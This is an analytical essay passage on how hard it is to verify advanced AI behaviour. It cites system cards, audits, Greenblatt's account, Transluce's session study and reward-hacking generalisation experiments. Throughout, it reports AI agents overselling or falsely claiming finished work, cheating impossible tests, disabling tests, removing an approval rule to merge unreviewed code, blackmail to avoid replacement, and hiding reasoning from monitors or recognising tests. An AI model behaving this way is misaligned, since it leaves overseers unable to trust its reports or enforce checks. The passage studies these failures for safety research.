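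OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores such tests by combining the share of real cases that the second model, the monitor, catches with the share of innocent cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score badly. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, so the reasoning contains useful information.

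Averaged across the tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. In some tests, the problem remained even when the reasoning was longer. On one set of health questions, the testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other explanations for them. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate, but a supervisor who read only Astra's account could easily mistake cheating for routine cleanup.

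Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it, then answered correctly. The question asked only for a fact, so the model may not have needed to reason, but there was no clue in its written reasoning to how it reached the answer.

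OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI found no evidence Astra can conceal the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. It also notes that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. That caveat doesn't apply to the health questions or the coding tasks, where nobody told the model to hide anything. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

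Written reasoning is therefore better at establishing a bad motive than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it is going beyond its task and then does so, that is strong evidence of a bad motive. If its reasoning mentions no such thing, it may have had no such motive, or it may have written down less of its reasoning. The Hugging Face records are fairly convincing because they contain many open admissions. But they come mostly from an internal model that the investigators could not question, so Astra's scores don't show how complete the records are.

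Developers can also damage this evidence. If training rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model could learn to write it in the same way that coding agents learn to pass visible tests. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought.

### When intent does not matter

A program's purpose sometimes doesn't matter as long as the program behaves correctly. Nobody needs to know why someone supplied the correct prime factors of a number. If the discount function accepts only 10 million combinations of price and percentage, and a tester runs them all in an environment where the function can't affect anything else, the author's reasons make no difference to whether the shop can use it.

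Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI system can do useful work without wanting to please people. It might want to make apples at a time when people want apples. But it would go on making apples if people decided they wanted oranges. A supervisor who knew only that the apples were good could not predict this.

The objection therefore holds when the check covers every behavior that could do harm and nobody uses the result to predict what the author will do elsewhere. It also roughly holds when failures are visible and easy to undo, as when a shop loses a few coats before someone notices. Failures in much everyday programming are of this kind, and companies can reasonably accept such code without asking about the author's motives.

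Most large programs don't meet the first condition, because tests only sample what the programs do. The second condition fails whenever the same author keeps working. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 changes to a company's software and a reviewer finds that one of them lets strangers read customer records. The faulty code would be the same whether the agent wrote it by mistake or deliberately. If it was a mistake, repairing it might take half an hour. If it was deliberate, the company also has to examine the other 999 changes, which would take about 500 hours at half an hour each.

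Motives also affect which remedy will work. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face only to get solutions, better protection for the solutions might have removed the reason for the attack. It would have done little to stop agents that were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

A defender of the objection could answer that "intent" is just shorthand for how an author would behave in cases nobody has checked, and that a complete check would make it unnecessary. That is fair, and it means intent matters more when more remains unchecked, so it matters far more for a million lines of code that no person has read than for a function with 10 million inputs. It matters most where a single failure would be irreversible. As Carlsmith points out, people can't verify safety in such cases by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, so at least some of their confidence has to come from knowledge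 of the process.

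## Why the behavior of an advanced AI is harder to check than a program

The second premise of the special-case argument is that checking the open-ended behavior of an advanced AI takes a lot of work and is still far from conclusive. Two contrasting jobs show why. In one, an agent writes a sorting function, which takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. In the other, an AI advises a country's health ministry for a year, reading reports, drafting memos for the minister and recommending how to spend money. In the spring it proposes closing 12 small maternity wards and moving their staff to larger hospitals.

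### A sorting function and a ministry's adviser

| What makes a check easy | Sorting function | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed specification | Two short conditions | Officials, doctors and voters disagree |
| Repeatable runs | Same list, same result | The year happens once |
| An isolated environment | A sealed computer is enough | The advice takes effect through people |
| A quick verdict | Under a second | Years, for many effects |
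| A test that looks like real use | A list is a list | A mock ministry may look like one |
| Failures that do no harm | The tester discards a wrong list | Patients may suffer |

The specification for the sorting function requires that no number in the output be greater than the next, and that each value appear as often in the output as in the input. Without the second condition, a function that always returned an empty list would pass. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing test tasks for AI, suggests judging a specification's completeness by whether two experts who read it would write checkers that accept the same solutions. Two engineers would do so for lists of numbers. If the function sorted customer records by surname, one engineer might require customers called Smith to stay in their original order while the other didn't, but one more sentence in the specification would resolve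 the difference.

Two experts on health policy would write very different checkers for the adviser. One might count infant deaths, and the other might also count the hours women spend traveling while in labor. The minister could decide how much each measure should matter, but would have to make similar decisions about every new question that came up during the year.

The ministry could start 100 copies of the adviser with the same files and see how many propose closing the wards. That would show how stable the recommendation is, but the ministry can't close the wards 100 times under the same conditions to see how the results vary. The questions the adviser faces in the autumn will also depend on what the ministry did in the spring.

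Test designers try to isolate their tests from outside changes. METR advises its task writers to run online services on the test computer, so that the services behave the same way in every run. For example, a task that asks an agent to get around ChatGPT's safeguards is better with an openly available model running locally, because OpenAI could update ChatGPT at any time. METR also says it is unlikely to accept tasks about persuasion, which it considers very hard to evaluate objectively, even though much of an adviser's influence comes from persuading people.

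Results from the wards would come slowly. If each of the 12 wards handles 300 births a year and three babies in 1,000 die, the wards together see about 11 deaths a year, and chance alone will often move that number by three in either direction. A policy that raised the death rate by a fifth would cause about two more deaths a year. Even if nothing else about maternity care changed, the increase would take around nine years to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for distinguishing a real change from chance.

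The last two rows of the table cover matters that Wei's five conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* leave out. A program given a list of numbers can't tell whether a tester or a customer supplied it. It can still recognize particular test inputs, as the compiler with the table of stored outputs did, but only if its author knew those inputs in advance. An AI adviser can notice that a situation seems staged even if it has never met that situation before, perhaps because the minister's name appears nowhere else or the dilemma is suspiciously neat. If the adviser fails during its real work, the failure has already affected someone.

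These two jobs are extreme cases. Many AI tasks, such as answering questions about geography, are easy to check, and a new billing system lacks several of the sorting function's advantages. The comparison therefore supports the second premise for open-ended work like the adviser's, but not for everything an advanced AI does.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Writing the sorting function is a crisp task, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success, while much of the adviser's work is fuzzy and lacks agreed criteria. Bowkis and colleagues take this distinction from Leike and treat it as a spectrum.

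Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can say exactly which features make a picture show a bus, but people recognize buses reliably, so an AI can learn from their judgments. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous ether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed light needed to travel. The mistake lasted until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

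Systematic error is worse than ordinary disagreement because extra reviewers don't remove it. If nine reviewers judge a memo independently and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each reviewer's chance to 30 percent, the majority is right only about 10 percent of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

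*LLM verification* (2025), a blog post on how AI changes the judging of people's work, helps explain where such errors are likely. It separates internal properties, for which human judgment is the final authority, from external properties, which depend on facts about the world. A reader can judge in minutes whether the adviser's memo is clear, which is an internal property, but whether closing the wards will save lives is external. If developers train the adviser on its readers' approval, its memos will become clearer and more convincing whether or not the policies in them work.

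Programming tasks can be fuzzy too. According to *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on measuring AI abilities, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met. The essay argues that long software projects contain more of both kinds of fuzziness than the tasks in existing tests, and that this is the main reason to be cautious in interpreting the rapid growth of AI time horizons. This is plausible because test designers have good reason to avoid fuzzy work. *Good Benchmarks* tells them to reject any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun.

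### How a safety verdict could be wrong

Deciding whether an AI is safe is itself a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people and today's AI agents together study the next generation of agents. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, people deploy the new agent, and it helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

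To make a model better at mathematics, a developer can test it on mathematics, change the training and test it again. But the developer can't safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm to find out whether it would. Researchers instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the behavior that matters. The health ministry would face the same problem if it tested its adviser on 500 invented policy questions and had to decide what the results implied about the adviser's behavior in a real epidemic.

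The next step is to combine the evidence, and an assessment can go wrong here even if every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new agent isn't scheming but share an assumption that may be false. The effect can be large. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is scheming. An agent that isn't scheming always passes each study, and a schemer has a 50 percent chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, and a schemer would pass all ten studies in that case, the probability after ten passes is about 9 percent. Passing another 100 studies with the same assumption would barely lower it.

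AI agents could make such shared errors more common, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model under test could infer from the name what the researchers were looking for. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers hurry, and they can rely on arguments that people can't follow.

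The paper cites system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, as evidence that current models already make errors in their work. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The researchers could count these failures because they knew in advance that the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models misreport their work under pressure, but not how many errors get past reviewers who don't know the answer.

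Later results may not correct errors in such an assessment. Bowkis and colleagues write that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. A mistake about a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers it.

One proposed remedy is to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person might need to judge only the point on which the dispute depends. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to a stronger one. They add that existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. But they write that dividing the task remains useful as long as people judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often they do.

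The paper shows how a confident and wrong assessment could arise, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. Some of its reasons also apply to human researchers, who share assumptions and seek approval too. The claim that AI research would have more undetected errors is therefore a reasonable prediction with little direct evidence so far.

### Six ways for a task to be hard to verify

The phrase "hard to verify", which people often apply to both the adviser's work and alignment research, covers several different problems, and software has versions of all of them.

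| Difficulty | In software | In the adviser's year |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is unclear | A new product with a few pages of description | "Improve maternity care" |
| Checking takes a lot of skilled work | Reading a million lines of code | Tracing every claim in 400 memos |
| The answer comes late | Whether the design will be easy to change in five years | Whether closing the wards saved lives |
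| Reviewers share a blind spot | A security flaw of a kind that nobody knows about | A persuasive memo based on a popular error |
| The author may be hiding something | A backdoor | Advice slanted to make the adviser indispensable |
| The conclusive test is dangerous | Control software for an aircraft | A plan for a deadly epidemic |

The distinctions matter because each difficulty has its own remedy, if it has one. Money and AI assistance can reduce the work of tracing claims. People can clear up an unclear goal by deciding what they want. Late answers eventually arrive, and supervisors can sometimes avoid the wait by testing the AI on old questions whose answers are known. For example, the ministry could give the adviser the files from a past decision whose results are known. Those results might have been in the adviser's training data, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research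 agents on projects that people completed after the agents' training data ends.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes the compromises needed to test this kind of work on a large scale. Designers may use an imperfect AI judge, or measure how much of a human expert's answer the model reproduces. The second method would give the model no credit for a good idea that the experts had missed. The essay suggests that most people judge models from daily experience because such tests are so hard to make.

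The remaining difficulties are harder to solve with more money or time. Extra reviewers don't help if they share a blind spot, and a hostile author can adapt to whatever reviewers look for. Software engineers have partial answers to both problems, such as proofs that a program never reads outside its own memory. Nobody knows how to state an equivalent property for a year of an AI's policy advice, let alone prove it.

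### Checks that are dangerous to run

Charlie Griffin, who wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on the last difficulty in the table. He describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a dish harms nobody but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

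Developers who want economically useful AI have options between these extremes. Griffin's examples are training an AI to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. At each stage the feedback becomes more direct and the financial and legal risks rise, but gradually enough for the developer to learn along the way. Fuzzy tasks can also benefit from this kind of feedback. For example, it is hard to judge whether an idea for improving AI capabilities is good, but developers can eventually see whether it leads to better test scores.

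Griffin sees no equivalent series for making a superintelligent AI safe, because nobody can release a misaligned one, observe the catastrophe and correct the training. Safe substitutes, such as rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, are doubtful too. He adds that work on capabilities could produce a dangerous system, but argues that measuring success in that work isn't itself dangerous.

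The health ministry is in a better position. It could first let its AI adviser comment on past decisions, then have it write recommendations that officials compare with their own but don't follow. Next it could try the advice in one district. Checking much of a year's advice would be slow and costly but not dangerous. The exceptions are decisions that the ministry can't reverse or try out on a small scale, including how to respond in the first week of an epidemic.

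Engineers can't safely test some software in use either, but they can usually simulate more of its surroundings than they could for an advanced AI. A simulator can supply the readings an aircraft's sensors would give, though it may leave out some rare conditions. Simulating a country's doctors, newspapers and voters well enough to test a year of an AI's advice would be far harder.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "shaky verification" for deploying something before people can check it, and gives examples from outside AI. Chemists made the drug thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and banks sold complex bundles of debt before the crash of 2008. The paper contrasts these with using AI to predict the shapes of proteins or find mathematical proofs, where people can check the answer without understanding how the AI reached it. Because the distinction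 depends on the available checks, a compiler with a good test suite counts as easy to verify, while verification is shaky for a program that may contain a backdoor.

Others doubt that the asymmetry will be so sharp. A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI has improved rapidly but continuously, with small gaps between successive models. If that continues, a safety method may first fail in a model that can't yet cause a catastrophe. The same reader pointed out that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal.

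A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that developers can ultimately judge work on capabilities by something like revenue, and can try again after a failure, but can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. This is somewhat too strong for today's models, whose bad behavior often shows up in use, but it applies better to a model that could do irreversible harm.

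### How developers check behavior now

Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, describes a method called automated auditing in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). It uses three AI models:

1. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as an assistant for shopping on illegal websites, or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people.
2. The auditing agent talks to the model under test and tries to make it misbehave.
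3. A separate model reads the resulting record and judges the behavior.

An audit of the ministry's adviser might have the auditing agent play a minister who wants to suppress a report on deaths in a hospital. The adviser could refuse, offer a way to publish the report with context, or help suppress it, and the judge would score its response. In unit-test terms, the auditing agent supplies the input and the judge serves as the oracle, but both can make mistakes. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

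By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. Leike considers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. He also reports that "agentic misalignment", in which a model takes harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid being replaced, fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward, after Anthropic added training data and exercises aimed at it.

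These results matter because many researchers, including Leike, had feared that more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. They had reason to, since among earlier models trained heavily this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often exploited tests and o3 often lied. Leike writes that in early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now thinks aged badly.

But a rate near zero on a behavior that the developer trained against resembles a full score on visible tests. It shows that the training worked on situations like those in the audit. Whether the result holds elsewhere depends on how well the scenarios cover the situations the model will meet. An audit that lasts one conversation can't show how an AI adviser behaves after ten months, when officials have come to depend on it. The companies also mostly audited their own models with their own tools, so Leike's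 comparisons are informed but not independent.

### When the model recognizes the test

An audit can also give too favorable a result because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. More broadly, a clean result may mean that an AI is safe or that it is good at hiding dangerous actions. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the champion cyclist who for years denied using banned drugs.

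The effect on an audit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *u* be the share of situations in which a model misbehaves when it takes them to be real, and let *a* be the share of test scenarios it recognizes. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, the audit will find misbehavior at the rate

*m* = (1 − *a*) × *u*.

If *u* is 2 percent and the model recognizes none of the tests, the audit measures a rate of 2 percent. If the next model recognizes 80 percent of the tests, the audit measures 0.4 percent even though *u* hasn't changed. An auditor who sees the rate fall therefore needs separate evidence about *a* before concluding that the model improved.

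Leike reports that Anthropic saw early signs of evaluation awareness and used whitebox methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to estimate how much it mattered. While developing Opus 4.5, the company found that one set of training data caused a lot of the awareness and removed that data. The finished model was much less aware of evaluations and also much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding most of the bad behavior, reducing it should have made the audit results worse, so this is good evidence that some of the improvement was real. Leike's best guess is that awareness plays a minor role compared with Anthropic's progress, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

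This evidence is only as reliable as the estimate of the model's awareness, and the science behind such estimates is still developing. It also concerns a model from 2025, and Hubinger, another researcher at Anthropic, sees signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. A model's written reasoning may not reveal this awareness, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra showed that a newer model's written reasoning can be less informative than its predecessor's.

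Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by using material from real work. The ministry might rebuild last month's files and change one memo so that it tempts the adviser to hide something, but the adviser might notice that the changed memo doesn't fit the other files. Only monitoring the adviser during real work removes that risk, and some of the failures found that way will already have done harm. Making a test harder to recognize can therefore make a failure more harmful. The sorting function doesn't have this problem, because a tester can run it on a sealed computer with the same lists it will receive in use.

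### What people can still read

Encouraged by the progress in 2025, Leike argues that researchers don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, then let it work on the harder problem. People could supervise this AI because its work would be in their own field and at their own level, so they could understand it.

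He also thinks that researchers have made much of the field measurable. Audits measure the alignment of models in use. Automated attacks measure how well developers can contain a model that might be hostile. For methods in which a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, researchers use a score called performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Here *w* is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, and *c* and *s* are the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers and from the weak supervisor, respectively. If *w* is 60 percent, *c* is 90 and *s* is 75, the method has recovered half of the gap between *w* and *c*. An AI researcher can try many methods and keep those that raise the score. But calculating the score requires the correct answers, so it measures progress only on tasks that somebody can already check, and the best method may not work on the adviser's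 recommendations.

Leike acknowledges that his team devoted much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have little to improve. He hopes to compensate in other ways, such as letting models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results several times.

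A reader's reply to Leike's post challenges this, arguing that scientists correct one another because different groups make different mistakes, and that repeating a result many times with closely related models removes that protection. The reader adds that fuzzy judgments occur throughout research. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of them, including which results to plot and which patterns to report. Supervisors can't double-check them all or easily separate them from the crisp work.

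Leike's description of his team's work also weakens the claim that people can supervise what they can read. He reports that Claude writes almost all the research code and now does most of the reading of transcripts. People can still read the transcripts, which helps when something looks wrong, but if they seldom do, they won't catch a problem that Claude fails to report.

Evan Hubinger accepts much of the same evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and he thinks current models are pretty well aligned. But he argues that the cases so far have been the easy version of the problem, because people could verify that the models were misaligned. Those models wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning, misbehaved openly, and revealed their misalignment in invented scenarios. Researchers who can see a fault can change the training and check again. The hard version begins when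 a model does things too complex for people to evaluate, or when it hides its reasons well. On this view, success in 2025 is little evidence of how the hard version will go.

Hubinger is most worried about training AI on long tasks in the real world. Training an AI to run a business profitably over many months, for example, would favor models that gather resources and influence and avoid being switched off, because these help a business succeed. He says developers had done little of this when he wrote. An AI adviser trained on a full year of a ministry's approval would face similar pressures, since becoming hard to replace is one way to keep that approval.

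Leike agrees that alignment has a hard version. He writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", and that when people no longer understand what models do, improving them will feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Hubinger supports using AI to do alignment research. He and Leike differ mainly in emphasis, over whether AI can take over enough of the research while people can still follow it. In a breakdown of alignment research tasks, David Demitri Africa expects near-complete automation of well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but that is only part of the research.

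Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. For example, epidemiologists might establish that a memo on maternity wards contains a serious error, and researchers could then test whether people without medical training find it with AI help. In another proposed experiment, one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with its own AI assistance. If the second team found nearly all the errors, even as both sides used stronger models, Leike's plan would look much safer. Both experiments need someone who knows the right answer, so they would become harder to run as the tasks moved beyond what any expert could judge.

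## Whether good conduct on checkable code carries over to work that cannot be checked

People who can't judge an AI's work might still have reason to trust that work if the AI had learned good habits on work they can judge. An agent trained with tests that catch most bad code might learn to work carefully and report its results truthfully, and it might keep doing both when it advises a health ministry. The success of coding agents would then be much better evidence about advanced AI than the special-case argument implies. The step from the third premise to the conclusion assumes that these habits don't carry over, or that nobody can count on them to.

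### What a model could learn from good tests

Suppose developers train a model on code with good tests, and a health ministry then asks it whether to close 12 maternity wards. The model may have learned to do honest work, in which case it would still make mistakes about the wards but would tell the minister which figures it couldn't confirm. It may instead have learned only how to write code, so that its conduct as an adviser depends on the rest of its training. Or it may have learned to satisfy whoever checks its work. On code this habit looks like honesty, because good tests accept only programs that work. The minister can't test a memo that way, so the same habit would produce memos that convince the minister whether or not they are right.

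| What carries over | On well-tested code | On work that nobody can check | If developers train away cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Good programs | Mistakes, but the model admits what it doesn't know | Reports on other work become more accurate |
| Nothing | Good programs | Conduct depends on other training | Nothing changes elsewhere |
| Satisfying the checker | Good programs | Work that looks better than it is | Reports become more accurate only where the model expects a good check |

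Every row predicts good programs where code is well tested, so success there can't show which row is right. The evidence has to come from work with weak checks, or from experiments that change what a model learns on code and then measure its conduct elsewhere.

### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, described his own use of AI agents in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He found that they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

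In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a project so that it could handle several operations at once and allow interruptions. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no support for interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent wrote in its summary that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

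He often got such frank answers when he asked. This fits the idea that models learn to satisfy the checker, since the agent's account became accurate once somebody checked. Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to a jumble of habits that training rewarded, not to a plan or a wish to do harm. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. If so, models may have learned to oversell directly on those tasks, and the habit need not have come from code.

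The account is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt often lets agents run unsupervised for long periods on work at the limit of their abilities, which he says probably makes the problems more common or easier to see. Part of the pattern could also arise because hard-to-check tasks are more difficult. If a model fails on 5 percent of easy-to-check tasks and 50 percent of hard-to-check ones, and hides one in five failures of either kind, it will oversell 1 percent of the easy-to-check tasks and 10 percent of the hard-to-check ones, even though it is equally honest about its failures on both.

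An employee of an AI company wrote the most detailed reply. The essay had convinced the employee that the faults were more common than expected. But the employee listed worse behavior that had seemed plausible a few years earlier in models this capable, such as seeking power across many situations, subverting training, or strategically covering up mistakes. The employee argued that models that merely follow bad habits are easier to catch and mostly just less useful, but still didn't think current models were aligned enough to automate alignment research.

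Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but he had never expected much scheming at this level of ability. He thinks he would have given it about a 2 percent chance, so its absence changed his views only a little. Another commenter pointed to a report that Claude Mythos Preview had failed to start a subtask and then invented technical reasons for the delay when the user asked about it. The company employee replied that such examples were rare and came from early versions of the model.

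Other readers questioned whether all of this was an alignment problem. A model may do sloppy work because it can't do better, and it may not know the work is sloppy. One commenter thought this was the more serious danger in alignment research, since better conduct would not remove it.

Two replies complicate the claim that the problem is specific to hard-to-check work. One reader wrote that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released days after the essay, was better at completing whole tasks. Another reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test in ordinary code, then claimed, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. The tests caught the fault, but the agent still gave a false account of it.

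### Overselling in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* followed up on Greenblatt's observations by measuring how often such behavior occurs. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behavior, collected about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from its own staff. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. Under the rubric, an agent oversold its work if its messages would give a reasonable user a better impression than the record supported and an accurate report would have been easy. It evaded monitoring if it weakened a check on its own work without permission, for example by switching off tests that had to pass.

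The judge also marked cases as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, a broken tool returned 16 empty replies to an agent's questions, and the agent saved a list of decisions the user had supposedly made. In another, an agent removed a rule requiring someone else to approve its change, merged the change, and then restored the rule.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own use |
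|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Overselling was six times as common in the public sessions as in those of Transluce's staff. The mix of models could account for part of this. Within SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 62.2 percent of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 34.5 percent with Opus 4.6 and 17.4 percent with Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 rate comes from only 46 sessions, but it is still three times the staff rate. Transluce warns against ranking the models by these rates, because people use different models for different tasks.

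Session length could also matter, because the figures count sessions and a longer session gives an agent more chances to overstate something. If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being oversold, about 6 percent of sessions with three claims will contain at least one oversold claim, compared with about 35 percent of sessions with 21 claims. A difference in length could produce the whole gap between the two collections, even if agents oversold claims at the same rate in both.

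The users and their projects also differed. Transluce's staff study AI misbehavior, so they may give clearer instructions or choose tasks that suit agents better. Project rules also affect monitor evasion, since an agent can skip a review only if the project requires one. Almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person had written detailed review rules.

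The judge can make mistakes too. Transluce had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each "severe" verdict, but not against the milder ones, which make up nearly all of the 34.7 percent. The judge also had trouble spotting when an agent left something out, which would make the rates too low.

All of these sessions involved coding, so the study doesn't compare checkable with uncheckable work. But it shows that agents misreport their work even where an accurate report would have taken little effort. If the rate of overselling can differ sixfold between two sets of coding sessions, a rate measured on code is a poor guide to how often an agent would oversell policy advice.

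### Cheating that spreads, and cheating that doesn't

A more direct way to find out whether conduct carries over is to teach a model to cheat on code and then examine its behavior elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known experiment of this kind. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe its steps:

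1. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. One trick makes a program exit with a signal for success before the tests have run.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these tricks worked.
3. They tested it on matters unrelated to the coding tasks, such as whether it would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

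The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved on the unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent, and says it included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Preventing the cheating reduced the effect, as did safety training on a wide variety of situations and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheating is allowed. A common explanation for why inoculation prompting helps is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to disobey.

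If this result holds generally, conduct on code influences conduct elsewhere, which might give some hope to people who expect honest habits to spread. But researchers who repeated the experiment with openly available models got weaker results.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to cheat in most versions of the experiment, but wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8 percent of cases on average across six tests, mostly because of a single test in which it framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. Its average on the other five tests was 2.4 percent.

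When Golechha and colleagues penalized a model for moving too far from its original behavior, it still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about cheating, and wider misbehavior was more common.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider variety of coding tasks without telling them about any tricks. Both models discovered tricks on their own. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On unfamiliar tasks, the models cheated more often than before training, but often gave up after their first idea. Their scores on tests of sabotage, deception and similar misconduct stayed near zero. The result didn't change when the researchers told GPT-OSS that cheating would be evil and still rewarded it for cheating.

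Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. They suggest that invented documents about cheating may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character, which would help explain the stronger effect in Anthropic's study. They also admit their training may have been too weak or too limited to software. The two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of insecure code.

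*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a model learned to cheat when as little as 1 percent of its training examples showed cheating, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other tasks. The paper leaves open whether cheating extends beyond code. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

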